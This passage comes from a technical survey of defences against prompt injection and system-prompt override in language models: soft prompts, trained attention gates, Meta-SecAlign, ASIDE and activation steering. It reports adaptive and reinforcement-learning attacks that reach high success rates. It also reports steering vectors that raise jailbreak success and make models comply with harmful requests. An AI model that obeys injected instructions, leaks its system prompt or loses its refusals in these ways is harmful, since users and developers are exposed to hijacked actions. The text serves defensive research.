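AREA prevents nearly as much leakage as the two replacement methods and preserves much more of the application's behaviour, probably because it keeps the written prompt. A soft prompt trained on a few examples can't capture every rule of a complex product. V-Steer barely improved the protection of system prompts on the same model, though the test was different. AREA is some evidence that a soft prompt can help a model follow a system rule over a user's request, but only for one rule with a fixed refusal. A developer could try the same method on "answer in English" by replacing the refusal with an English reply.

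Each system prompt needs its own soft prompt, which takes about nine minutes to train on one H200 GPU. Attacks designed around AREA's mechanism mostly failed, with leakage scores of 1.00 to 1.34. A stronger test involved picking the most successful attempts by comparing the replies with the true system prompt, which a real attacker couldn't do. After 90 rounds, the replies' similarity to the system prompt had risen to about 0.67, mostly through paraphrases. Changing the weight on the usability loss restored some protection.

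AgentScope, an open-source framework for building agents, couldn't accept embeddings, so Yang and colleagues converted the soft prompt to ordinary tokens. Leakage still fell substantially in three agents built on Qwen3-30B, so the text version keeps some of the benefit, at least for this narrower task.

A developer might want to combine AREA with DefensiveTokens, since they address different threats. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) shows how to train soft prompts so that they can be combined. Each soft prompt is trained separately, but in half of the examples it follows 128 to 256 tokens from other questions in the same domain. This trains it to work after other prompts too. Neither defence uses this kind of training, so a developer who combines them should test both protections again.

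## Training per-head attention gates

An attention gate is a trained number inside the model that scales how much one head attends to tokens of a given trust level. A soft prompt, by contrast, trains a few vectors at the model's input. In *Heads of Security* (October 2026), Shilov, Yang and colleagues train a small table of gates for every head and leave the model's weights frozen. The method falls between hand-set attention steering, such as InstABoost, where a developer picks the same boost for every head, and fine-tuning, which can change almost anything the model does.

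### A table of gates in every head

The application labels every token as trusted, untrusted or template. System messages, user messages and the model's own output are trusted, tool output is untrusted, and the chat template's markers are template tokens. When token $n$ attends to token $j$, the head adds one term to the raw score:

$$s_j' = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \ln \sigma\left(g_{c_n,c_j}\right), \qquad \sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

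Here $c_n$ and $c_j$ are the labels of the two tokens, $g$ is the trained number for that pair of labels, and $\sigma$ maps $g$ to a value between 0 and 1. As with InstABoost, the added term multiplies the token's unnormalized weight, in this case by $\sigma(g)$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives 0.45 of its attention to the user's request, 0.45 to an injected command in a tool result, and 0.10 to template markers. Gates of 1, 0.1 and 0.9 change these weights to 0.45, 0.045 and 0.09. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.77, 0.08 and 0.15. This increases the request's weight relative to the command's by a factor of 10, as would an InstABoost constant of $B = \ln 10 \approx 2.3$, but here training sets the constant separately for each head and can make it negative.

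The table depends on both labels, so a head can keep the user's tokens from attending to a web page while the page's tokens attend to each other as usual. The gates also act from the start of prefill, so they limit what trusted tokens copy from a tool result, whereas V-Steer edits the cache after the copying.

If all tokens have the same label, every weight gets the same factor, which cancels:

$$\frac{\sigma(g)\,e^{s_t}}{\sum_u \sigma(g)\,e^{s_u}} = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}} = \alpha_t$$

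The model then behaves exactly as it did before training. This guarantee is weaker in practice, because every chat prompt contains template markers with their own label. In gpt-oss-20b, each head also has a "sink" that absorbs excess attention. The sink has its own gate, so training can change the output even for a prompt with a single label.

Three labels give $3 \times 3 = 9$ gates per head. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, so the method trains

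$$80 \times 64 \times 9 = 46{,}080$$

numbers. The sink raises the count to 12 per head in gpt-oss-20b, or 18,432 in all.

### Two rivals: preference fine-tuning and rotated embeddings

*SecAlign* (2024) treated resistance to injection as a preference that a model can learn. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, improved the recipe:

1. A program takes an instruction with some data to work on and inserts an unrelated instruction into the data, which gives the input $x$.
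2. The undefended model answers the original instruction without the injection. This is the preferred reply, $y_w$. It also answers the injected instruction alone, which gives the rejected reply, $y_l$.
3. Training minimizes the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

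Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $\beta$ is a fixed scale. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred reply's probability under $\pi_\theta$ to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ grows relative to the same ratio for the rejected reply.

The older recipe put every injection at the end of the data, and models learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent's prompt, the last instruction is often the user's request. Trained this way, Llama-3.3-70B completed 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84.5% when about half the injections came at the start.

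Shilov and colleagues train their gates with the same loss and data derived from the same source. The main difference is therefore what training can change, since Meta-SecAlign's adapter for the 70B model has 349 million parameters. (They call the newer recipe SecAlign, but the name Meta-SecAlign keeps it apart from the older one.)

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the input instead, rotating the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, two coordinates at a time, so that $(3, 1)$ becomes $(-1, 3)$. The word "forward" then has one embedding in an instruction and a perpendicular one in an email. The model learns to use this difference through ordinary fine-tuning, with no attack examples.

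ASIDE's separation score is high if a model follows an unrelated command when it appears in the instructions but not when it appears in the data. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the rotation raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points on six models. It also lowered the average success rate of one set of injections from 14.7% to 4.9%. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected commands unrotated embeddings, the model obeyed almost twice as often, so the rotation contributes to the protection. All these tests were single-turn.

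### Adaptive attacks as the standard of evidence

Low attack success on a fixed list of injections is weak evidence of security, because real attackers change their text until something works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success near zero. They tuned automated attacks to each defence, ran them with large amounts of compute, and held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Attack success exceeded 90% against most of the defences.

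Meta-SecAlign was one of them. Fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time on AgentDojo, and an adaptive search raised this to 96%. When the defense was to repeat the user's task after each tool result, attack success similarly rose from as little as 1% to over 95%. On a selected subset of cases, human contestants together broke every one, while the automated search broke 69%.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a defence is not robust if any adaptive attack breaks it, and that surviving such attacks doesn't prove it is secure. Newer evaluations apply this standard. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, refines its attacks separately for each defence, using up to 10 rounds of feedback from the defended agent.

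### Attackers trained against the gates

Shilov and colleagues used RL-Hammer, which trains a small language model by reinforcement learning to write injections. The attacker, Llama-3.1-8B, practised on 310 cases from InjecAgent and earned a reward when the target called the attacker's tool. Each attacker also practised on an easier target, which gave it some early successes to learn from. The table shows attack success on 100 new cases, with gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort:

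| Attacker trained against | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, no defence | 95% | 27% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b with Meta-SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-20b with gates | 89% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model | 87% | 31% | 2% |

On Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest attacker succeeded 99% of the time without a defence, 82% with Meta-SecAlign and 1% with gates. InjecAgent's fixed injections never worked on gpt-oss-20b at this reasoning effort, even without a defence, so a test using only those injections would have shown no vulnerability.

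The gates make the attack harder, but this kind of attack could probably succeed more than 10% of the time. The attacker trained against the gates did worse than the one trained against Meta-SecAlign because it rarely earned a reward in training, succeeding in only 3.2% of attempts on gpt-oss-20b and none on Llama. At low reasoning effort, it succeeded in 40% of training attempts and 36% of new cases. A harder test would be to take the attacker that had already beaten Meta-SecAlign and continue training it against the gates.

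The white-box attack is more informative because the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, rewrote an attack program over 50 rounds to defeat the gates. The best version optimizes 120 tokens that follow the injection. On 100 AgentDojo cases, it needed about $6 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations to reach 50% success against the gates, compared with $2.2$–$2.3 \times 10^{16}$ against the undefended model and Meta-SecAlign. The ratio was similar on InjecAgent, where the gates increased the number of operations needed by a factor of 3.2 to 3.6.

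Tripling the compute an attacker needs is a modest gain. When allowed the full $10^{17}$ operations, the attack succeeded on 90% of InjecAgent cases with gates, 95% with no defence and 100% with Meta-SecAlign. On Llama, each attack took so much more compute that Shilov and colleagues could test only 20 examples. The attack succeeded on 12 with no defence, 6 with Meta-SecAlign and 7 with gates. The difference between 6 and 7 is too small to rank the two defences.

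### Few-shot prompts and longer conversations

The gates' clearest advantage over fine-tuning is in ordinary use. A few-shot prompt shows the model several solved examples before the real question. The table gives accuracy (in %) on arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and two multiple-choice tests, with all content marked as trusted:

| Model | GSM8K, 1 example | MMLU, none | MMLU, 5 examples | MMLU-Pro, none | MMLU-Pro, 5 examples |
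|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.6 | 83.0 | 82.3 | 72.0 | 68.3 |
| with Meta-SecAlign | 70.9 | 82.8 | 54.4 | 71.6 | 59.4 |
| with ASIDE | 93.2 | 83.2 | 74.1 | 71.7 | 52.1 |
| with gates | 92.3 | 83.2 | 80.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.7 | 84.5 | 82.8 | 67.8 | 56.3 |
| with Meta-SecAlign | 2.0 | 84.5 | 28.4 | 68.6 | 16.1 |
| with gates | 93.2 | 85.0 | 82.4 | 67.9 | 54.8 |

All the defences look harmless when the prompt contains no examples. With examples, Meta-SecAlign's 70B model often answers one of them instead of the final question. This failure depends on how the examples are formatted. The same model scores 81.7 on MMLU and 54.0 on MMLU-Pro when each example has its own conversation turn, as in Chen and colleagues' evaluation.

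Shilov and colleagues found a related problem in a test of 100 multi-turn conversations, each with three unrelated tasks, one of which came with untrusted data. Llama-3.3-70B completed 97–100% of the tasks at every turn, and the version with gates did nearly as well. Meta-SecAlign completed only 43% at the second turn when the untrusted data appeared there. When the data appeared in the first turn, it completed 71% at the second turn and 82% at the third, although those turns contained only trusted text. In one conversation about Thai food, the user asked for a cookie recipe and the model gave one for Pad Thai. When the next question was about something else, the model continued with the Pad Thai.

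Both methods used single-turn examples for training, so longer prompts were new to both. Shilov and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning is flexible enough to learn shortcuts that fit the training format, while gates can only redirect attention. This is plausible, and models trained with the older recipe tend to ignore the last instruction, which is a similar shortcut. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that more varied training data might fix Meta-SecAlign's failures.

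### Results on agent benchmarks

InjecAgent tests only the agent's next step after it receives a poisoned tool result. Other benchmarks run whole tasks:

| Benchmark | Task | Size used for the gates |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Office, chat, banking and travel tasks | Up to 95 tasks, over 900 attacked cases |
| AgentDyn | Shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks | 60 tasks, 560 attacked cases |
| WASP | Browsing Reddit and GitLab pages | 37 tasks, 84 attacked cases |
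| LLMail-Inject | Summarizing emails | 4,000 injections written by contestants |

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built the *AgentDyn* benchmark because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through. AgentDojo also contains few harmless instructions in tool output, so a defence that ignores every instruction there can still score well. Every AgentDyn task includes at least one harmless instruction that the agent needs to follow, such as a request to log in before checkout. The tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 on AgentDojo.

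These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B. Utility is the share of tasks completed with no attack, except on LLMail-Inject, where every prompt contains one.

| Benchmark | Measure | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Utility | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| | Attack success | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn | Utility | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| | Attack success | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
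| WASP | Utility | 66.5% | 62.7% | 62.2% |
| | Attack success | 7.6% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| LLMail-Inject | Utility under attack | 80.2% | 84.6% | 82.4% |
| | Attack success | 2.1% | 12.7% | 0.0% |

The gates had the lowest attack success on all four benchmarks but lost almost half of the model's utility on AgentDyn. The drop is only about nine of the 60 tasks, but utility under attack fell by a similar amount (from 30.9% to 18.4%), so it probably isn't noise. A likely cause is that AgentDyn puts helpful instructions in tool output, and the gates make it harder for any instruction there to influence the agent.

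That explanation must also fit Meta-SecAlign, which was trained on similar data and gained eight points. Its training may have fixed unrelated faults. On AgentDojo, Chen and colleagues traced a similar gain, seen only on this Llama model, to fewer missing tool calls and fewer loops. Such fixes could hide a failure to follow helpful instructions on AgentDyn. The test setup also matters a great deal, since Li and colleagues measured only 10.0% utility for the same undefended model and 55.0% for Meta-SecAlign.

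On gpt-oss-20b, the learning rate determines how much utility the gates cost:

| gpt-oss-20b | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.3% | 23.8% | 58.3% | 38.2% |
| Gates, rate 0.01 | 65.3% | 3.4% | 55.0% | 8.9% |
| Gates, rate 0.1 | 63.2% | 1.1% | 41.7% | 0.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign, rate 0.0001 | 60.0% | 2.2% | 55.0% | 13.6% |

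The main gpt-oss-20b results use the rate of 0.1, so a developer who prefers the milder gates for their utility can't assume that those gates also limit trained attackers to a 10% success rate.

ASIDE completed 9.5% of AgentDojo tasks and none on AgentDyn, mostly because the model announced tool calls without making them. Shilov and colleagues had to adapt ASIDE to a reasoning model and tried several versions, but its training examples contained no tool calls. The result shows that ASIDE is unusable for agents in this form, but it doesn't rule out using rotated embeddings for them.

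Broken tool calls can also make a defence look secure. Chen and colleagues report 0.5% attack success for Meta-SecAlign on InjecAgent. When Shilov and colleagues reproduced that test's text format, 90–95% of the model's replies were invalid, which the test counts as failed attacks. With the model's normal tool format, attack success was 5%, compared with 16% for undefended Llama.

### What the gates learned

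For trusted tokens, most heads learned to shift attention away from untrusted text, but a minority learned to shift towards it. Shilov and colleagues suspected that this minority helps the model notice injections. To test this, they asked gpt-oss-20b to summarize emails and report any injected instructions, with different sets of gates switched on:

| Gates in use | Obeys the injection and sends an email | Reports the injection |
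|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Only those that turn away from untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Only those that turn towards it | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

The full set of gates lowers the rate at which the model reports injections from 11.0% to 3.1%, so a user of the defended model is less likely to learn that an email contained an attack. Using only the minority of gates that turn towards untrusted text raises the reporting rate about two and a half times, and the model obeys injections as rarely as it does with the full set. But the undefended model already obeyed fewer than 1% of these injections, so the test can't show whether those gates alone would stop stronger attacks.

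The gates also changed the readings of role probes on the hidden states. The probes identified tool output more reliably and scored injected commands as less like user text. This fits the link between role confusion and obeying injected commands, but it doesn't show that the change in readings caused the protection.

A simpler alternative is to reduce attention to untrusted text by the same factor in every head, with no training. Shilov and colleagues tried this on gpt-oss-20b with one fixed gate value $u$ for untrusted text and 0 for everything else. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, a value of $u = -2$ multiplies the relative weight of untrusted text by $0.119/0.5 \approx 0.24$. In this table, utility is the share of tasks completed under attack:

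| Setting | Relative weight of untrusted text | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | 53.6% | 23.8% | 47.3% | 38.2% |
| $u = -2$ | 0.24 | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| $u = -3$ | 0.09 | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| $u = -4$ | 0.04 | 22.6% | Below 0.4% | 2.7% | Below 0.4% |
| Trained gates, rate 0.05 | Varies by head | 61.8% | 1.7% | 45.9% | 3.9% |

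Uniform suppression at $u = -3$ stops about as many attacks as the trained gates, but the agent completes far fewer tasks, especially on AgentDyn. The agent needs some heads to use tool output, and suppressing every head by the same factor weakens those heads along with the ones that carry out instructions. Mild suppression can still help a developer who can't train gates. At $u = -2$, it halved attack success on AgentDojo and raised the number of tasks completed under attack.

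### Where the gates apply

The application has to label text as trusted or untrusted because the gates can't determine this. If a tool result mixes reliable and unreliable text, each part needs its own label. On WASP, for example, Shilov and colleagues labelled fixed interface elements as trusted and anything a user could have written as untrusted. Some tasks require the agent to follow external instructions, such as the steps for installing a software package. The application would have to mark those instructions as trusted, which removes the gates' protection against them.

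The method also requires standard attention. Some newer architectures use linear attention, which does not compute a separate weight for each earlier token, so a gate has no such weights to scale.

These gates do little to resolve conflicts between system and user messages, because both have the trusted label. Conflicting instructions such as "answer in English" and "answer in French" would get the same factor in every head. A separate label for system text would increase the table to 16 gates per head, or 81,920 for the 70B model, and training would need examples in which system and user messages conflict. Shilov and colleagues trained only the three-label version, so it is an open question whether training gates can also make a model rank instructions.

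## Side effects and how to detect them

An intervention that makes a model obey its system message can also damage its replies. Trained gates cut the number of AgentDyn tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed by almost half, and V-Steer can erase facts that lie in a suppressed span. A compliance score doesn't show either loss, and some kinds of damage raise the score.

### Broken text and ignored questions

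Guardieiro and colleagues had a language model rate replies on two scales from 0 to 2. Fluency measures whether the text is grammatical and makes sense. Relevance measures whether the reply tries to answer the question, even if the answer is wrong. The table rates sample replies to "How do you define art?" when the instruction asks for sadness:

| Method | Strength | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
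| Difference-of-means vector | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| SpotLight | Target 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| SpotLight | Target 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| InstABoost | Multiplier 3 | 2 | 2 |
| InstABoost | Multiplier 19 | 1 | 2 |

The stronger vector produced repetitive text about grief and loss. SpotLight at the higher target produced readable sentences about feeling sad that didn't answer the question. Averages over two whole tasks show the same pattern as strength rises. Fluency collapses with vectors and relevance drops steeply with SpotLight, while InstABoost loses only a little of each.

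This comparison is somewhat unfair to SpotLight, because a target of 0.4 is above the 0.1–0.3 range that Guardieiro and colleagues searched for their main results. Still, the two formulas suggest why SpotLight disrupts the model's use of the question sooner than InstABoost does. At a target of 0.4, SpotLight gives the instruction at least 29% of the attention even in heads that mainly attend to the question, whereas InstABoost barely changes those heads.

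A check for repeated word sequences would catch the loop but miss the reply that ignores the question. Guardieiro and colleagues chose the settings with the highest success rate among those with an average fluency of at least 1, and this rule would also catch the loop but miss the irrelevant reply. A developer needs to score relevance separately or, better, use tasks with known answers.

### The right format with the wrong answer

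Kang and Kim did the latter. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, added a format instruction to arithmetic problems and scored the format and the answer separately. These are the results (in %) for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Prompt with solved examples | 98.9 | 87.1 |
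| PASTA, unmarked weights × 0.01 | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA, unmarked weights × 0.1 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| SpotLight, target 0.3 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight, target 0.1 | 95.4 | 78.7 |

PASTA's strongest setting would rank first in a test of format alone, even though it lowers the model's arithmetic score by 35 points. Kang and Kim treat 0.3 as SpotLight's default target, but Venkateswaran and Contractor used 0.1 in their own tests, so the 4-point loss at 0.1 is the fairer figure for SpotLight. Any comparison should also include solved examples in the prompt, which gave almost the same format accuracy as the best steering and improved the answers too.

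V-Steer can also reduce a model's general ability. Zeng and colleagues measured this for the whole-message variant on Llama-3.1-8B. The table sets its accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU beside its compliance on the short conflicts from *Control Illusion*:

| Setting | Compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.8% | 66.1% |
| Boost only | 42.5% | 64.2% |
| Boost, user's values reduced by 25% | 60.6% | 64.2% |
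| Boost, user's values reduced by 75% (default) | 82.9% | 57.6% |

At its default strength, V-Steer lowers MMLU by 8.5 points. Boosting accounts for 1.9 of those points, and adding mild suppression raises compliance by 18 points without lowering MMLU further. Stronger suppression accounts for the other 6.6 points, as expected, because the MMLU question is in the user message that V-Steer weakens. The default setting lowered IFEval by only 2.3 points and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, by 1.9, so a developer who tested only those two would have missed most of the damage.

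Zeng and colleagues could not run the exact-constraint version on these benchmarks because they contain no conflicting constraints to mark. In a product, that version should not harm responses to ordinary requests if the program correctly finds no conflict. It is unknown how much harm it does when the program detects a conflict that isn't there.

### Harm when nothing conflicts

*IHEval*'s aligned setting is a more direct test. Zeng and colleagues call V-Steer's average loss of 2.0 points there largely benign, but the average hides larger changes:

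| Task | Unsteered | Change with V-Steer |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting, single turn | 71.1 | −2.9 |
| Formatting, multiple turns | 68.1 | +3.2 |
| Extraction | 77.1 | −2.4 |
| Generation | 48.9 | +3.1 |
| Classification | 96.9 | −2.9 |
| Resisting hijacking | 66.2 | −8.6 |
| Protecting the system prompt | 64.1 | −7.5 |

The average also includes the two tool tasks, on which Llama's score had little room to fall. Without them, the average loss is 2.6 points. Scores fell most on the two safety tasks, for which a developer is most likely to want steering. Zeng and colleagues don't explain why, but suppression may hide user text that the model must read to apply the rule. For example, one hijacking task requires the model to check whether the user typed a secret code.

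### Safety scores that rise as the text breaks down

When instructions do conflict, incoherent output can raise the hijacking score. The cost shows up in the other tasks when Zeng and colleagues raise V-Steer's boost setting, whose default is 2.5, and keep suppression fixed at 1.0:

| Boost setting | Extraction | Classification | Resisting hijacking | Average over nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
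| 1.5 | 46.3 | 95.0 | 30.0 | 42.0 |
| 2.5 | 29.8 | 84.2 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| 3.0 | 26.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 44.8 |
| 4.0 | 23.0 | 26.7 | 90.0 | 38.7 |

Each task has only 30 samples, so small differences mean little, but the trend is clear. The safety score triples while the model loses most of its ability to classify text. The average score is highest at a strength of 3.0, where extraction has already fallen by almost half, so choosing the setting with the best average would select a damaged model. Some of the rise in the safety score may reflect real resistance at moderate strengths. Distinguishing that resistance from damage requires checking the other tasks or reading the outputs.

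*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example, in which a vector added to Qwen3.5-27B makes it comply with harmful requests. The share of replies that were both harmful and coherent rose from 0.32% at strength 1 to 37.38% at strength 2.5, then fell to 0% at strength 5. Only 4 of the 313 replies at strength 5 were coherent, so the drop did not show that the model had become safe again. A safety rate, like genuine SCR, should be reported with the share of coherent replies.

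### What vectors do to refusals

A steering vector built for an unrelated trait can change how often a model refuses harmful requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. Each vector was made by contrastive activation addition, which takes the difference between the model's mean activations for the two answer letters of multiple-choice questions.

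Depending on the trait and model, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. For a jailbreak that dictates the opening words of the reply, the average change across traits and steering strengths ranged from 1.4 points on Qwen2.5-3B to 20.6 on Qwen2.5-14B. Without a jailbreak, the changes were typically below 15 points.

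Li and colleagues trace the effect to the refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, the difference between a model's average states on harmful and on harmless requests. Jailbreaks succeed more often when a steering vector points against this direction and less often when it points along it. On five of the six models, a vector's alignment with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors, although the reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model. Side effects on harmless requests follow the same pattern. On Qwen models, a vector that pointed along the refusal direction sharply increased false refusals, and one that pointed against it reduced them.

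The obvious repair is to remove the overlapping part of the vector before adding it:

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

The similarity is a good warning sign, but removing it typically shrank the change in jailbreak success by only 15–25%. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because refusal involves more than one direction, or because later layers restore the part that was removed.

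Cao and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, measured the average change in its hidden states, and added that change to the original model as a steering vector. On one set of harmful requests, the steered Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful, coherent replies 23.3% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the fine-tuned model and none for the original. The paper's title slightly overstates the result. The benchmarks consist of direct requests for harmful help, so they show that the vector weakens refusals across many topics, which is narrower than general misalignment.

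Neither study tested a vector for precedence, so their figures don't directly apply to one. Cao and colleagues' vectors come from harmful training data, and vectors from secure code had no comparable effect, so a vector built from harmless conflicts between system and user instructions could well be much safer. But the closest evidence suggests more risk. Cao and colleagues cite Xiong and colleagues (2026), who found that vectors that enforce output formats such as JSON increased jailbreak success, and the layer-12 vector that raised system compliance on Llama-3.1-8B came partly from JSON conflicts. A precedence vector might also increase false refusals, because the model may represent refusing a user and overruling a user similarly.

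Attention steering and V-Steer add no fixed vector that could be compared with the refusal direction. They can still change how often a model refuses. In one benchmark, PASTA made two models refuse every harmless question. A practical way to check any of these methods is to run harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound harmful, with and without steering, and compare the refusals.

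### Damage that builds up over a conversation

A steering vector that works in a single reply can make later replies worse. Adding the vector to a token's hidden state changes the keys and values that later layers compute for that token, and these are stored in the cache. In the next turn, new tokens attend to the altered keys and values and also receive the vector themselves, so its effect accumulates. *Improving Activation Steering*, the project page for the 2026 paper *Prompt–Activation Duality*, calls this cache contamination. It reports that coherence declined over the turns even when single replies looked good, but stayed stable with a system prompt that had the same aim, so long context alone can't explain the decline.

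The proposed remedy, Gated Cropped Attention-Delta steering, measures what a system prompt adds to the output of attention and adds that smaller signal at the same place, with a gate that sets the strength for each token. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average drift in coherence shrank from −18.6 to −1.9, and expression of the intended trait at turn 10 rose from 78.0% to 93.1%. These experiments steer personas, and no user contradicts the system message, so it is an open question whether the remedy keeps system instructions ahead of conflicting user instructions over many turns.

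A developer can test for contamination by rebuilding the cache partway through a conversation, running the text so far through the unsteered model and then continuing with steering. If coherence recovers, the stored states caused the problem; if it doesn't, the cause is more likely the wording of the earlier replies or the vector itself.

V-Steer has a related hazard because its edited values stay in the cache. A program that edited the same system message at each turn would multiply the original values by $3.5^2 = 12.25$ on the second turn and by about 43 on the third. Saving the original values and starting every edit from them avoids this.

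### Rejecting implausible tokens

A fixed strength is too strong for some tokens and too weak for others. Kang and Kim's method, DIRECTER, decides token by token:

1. The program runs the model without steering and notes the most likely token.
2. If no other token is at least half as likely, it keeps that token and skips steering.
3. Otherwise, it multiplies the stored keys of the marked instruction by 100 in every layer and runs the model again.
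4. It accepts the steered model's top token if the unsteered model rated that token at least half as likely as its own top token.
5. If not, it halves the number of steered layers, keeping those whose steering disturbs attention most, and tries again. If no attempt passes, it uses the unsteered result.

Multiplying a key by 100 multiplies the token's raw score by 100, so the token gets nearly all of the head's attention or almost none. This fits Kang and Kim's finding that factors from 10 to 100,000 work about equally well, and it explains why they adjust the number of layers instead of the factor.

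On the arithmetic test, DIRECTER followed the format 99.1% of the time and answered correctly 86.9% of the time, almost the same as with solved examples in the prompt. On IFEval, its accuracy was 81.8%, against 77.5% without steering. Steering randomly chosen prompt tokens gave 79.2%, so part of the gain may be unrelated to the instruction. Judged text quality did not fall (4.40 out of 5, against 4.39), and throughput dropped by about 16%. Kang and Kim also used steps 2 and 4 as a filter on PASTA and SpotLight, which recovered much of what those methods had lost at high strengths.

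The safeguard has a serious drawback when steering is meant to give system instructions precedence over user messages. Suppose the unsteered model gives a French opening word a probability of 0.70 and an English one 0.30. The English word would need at least 0.35 to pass, so the program keeps the French word, however strongly steering favours English. The rule therefore blocks corrections where the model is most confident in following the user. A lower threshold would let these corrections through, but also more bad tokens. Kang and Kim did not test conflicts between system and user messages.

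### One strength under changing conditions

In deployment, a developer chooses a strength once and can't retune it for every prompt. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, test vectors under this restriction, using multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as refusal and hallucination. They fix the strength on held-out data and then apply three gates:

| Gate | Requirement |
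|---|---|
| Control | The target answer averages a probability of at least 0.70, up by at least 0.15, and accuracy rises by at least 5 points with little variance |
| Utility | Accuracy on general benchmarks falls by no more than 2 points |
| Robustness | In the worst stress condition, the target answer keeps at least 80% of its normal probability |

The stress conditions include a role-playing preamble, answer labels changed from letters to numbers, and questions encoded in Base64, which turns text into letters and digits. For the refusal task, Ding and colleagues report results for every gate on four models, using vectors from contrastive activation addition and from a linear classifier. All eight combinations of vector and model failed the control gate. The contrastive activation addition vectors passed the utility gate on every model, and the classifier vectors passed it on none. Only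 contrastive activation addition on Gemma-7B passed the robustness gate.

The robustness result is weaker evidence about steering than it seems. Base64 was the worst condition in all eight cases, and it always left the target answer with a probability between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two options would give. These older models may be unable to read Base64. The one pass is also misleading. Gemma-7B passed because it kept 83% of its starting probability, falling from 0.58 to 0.48, while a vector that fell from 0.77 to 0.51 failed even though its probability was higher both before and after. A fair test would compare the steered and unsteered models under the same stress.

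The milder conditions are more informative. The role-playing preamble lowered the probability of the target answer by 0.11 to 0.15 on hallucination questions with Llama-2-7B, but raised it by 0.11 to 0.13 on refusal questions with Llama-2-13B. A vector's effect depends on the surrounding text, so a developer who changes the system prompt should measure that effect again.

The benchmark also shows that tuning for control alone can reduce general ability. Ding and colleagues chose the steering strength that gave the best control and measured general ability only afterwards. On Llama-2-7B, a vector derived by principal component analysis and tuned this way lowered scores by 20 points on the reading test RACE and 14 on MMLU.

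### Choosing a strength

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. **Measure the alternatives.** Run the unsteered model with the best available prompt, including solved examples. Steering has to beat that version.
2. **Collect enough prompts.** Write conflicts over the product's own rules, in both directions, and a matching set without conflicts. Zeng and colleagues tuned V-Steer on 30 conflicts, but with 30 prompts a measured rate of 50% is uncertain by about 18 points either way. With 400 it is uncertain by about 5.
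3. **Set the limits in advance.** Two points is a reasonable maximum loss on general ability. Apply a limit to each task and safety category, because V-Steer's average loss of 2.0 points without conflicts concealed one of 8.6.
4. **Raise the strength from zero.** Vary boosting and suppression separately. At each setting, record compliance, the share of usable replies, relevance, and accuracy on tasks whose material comes from the user.
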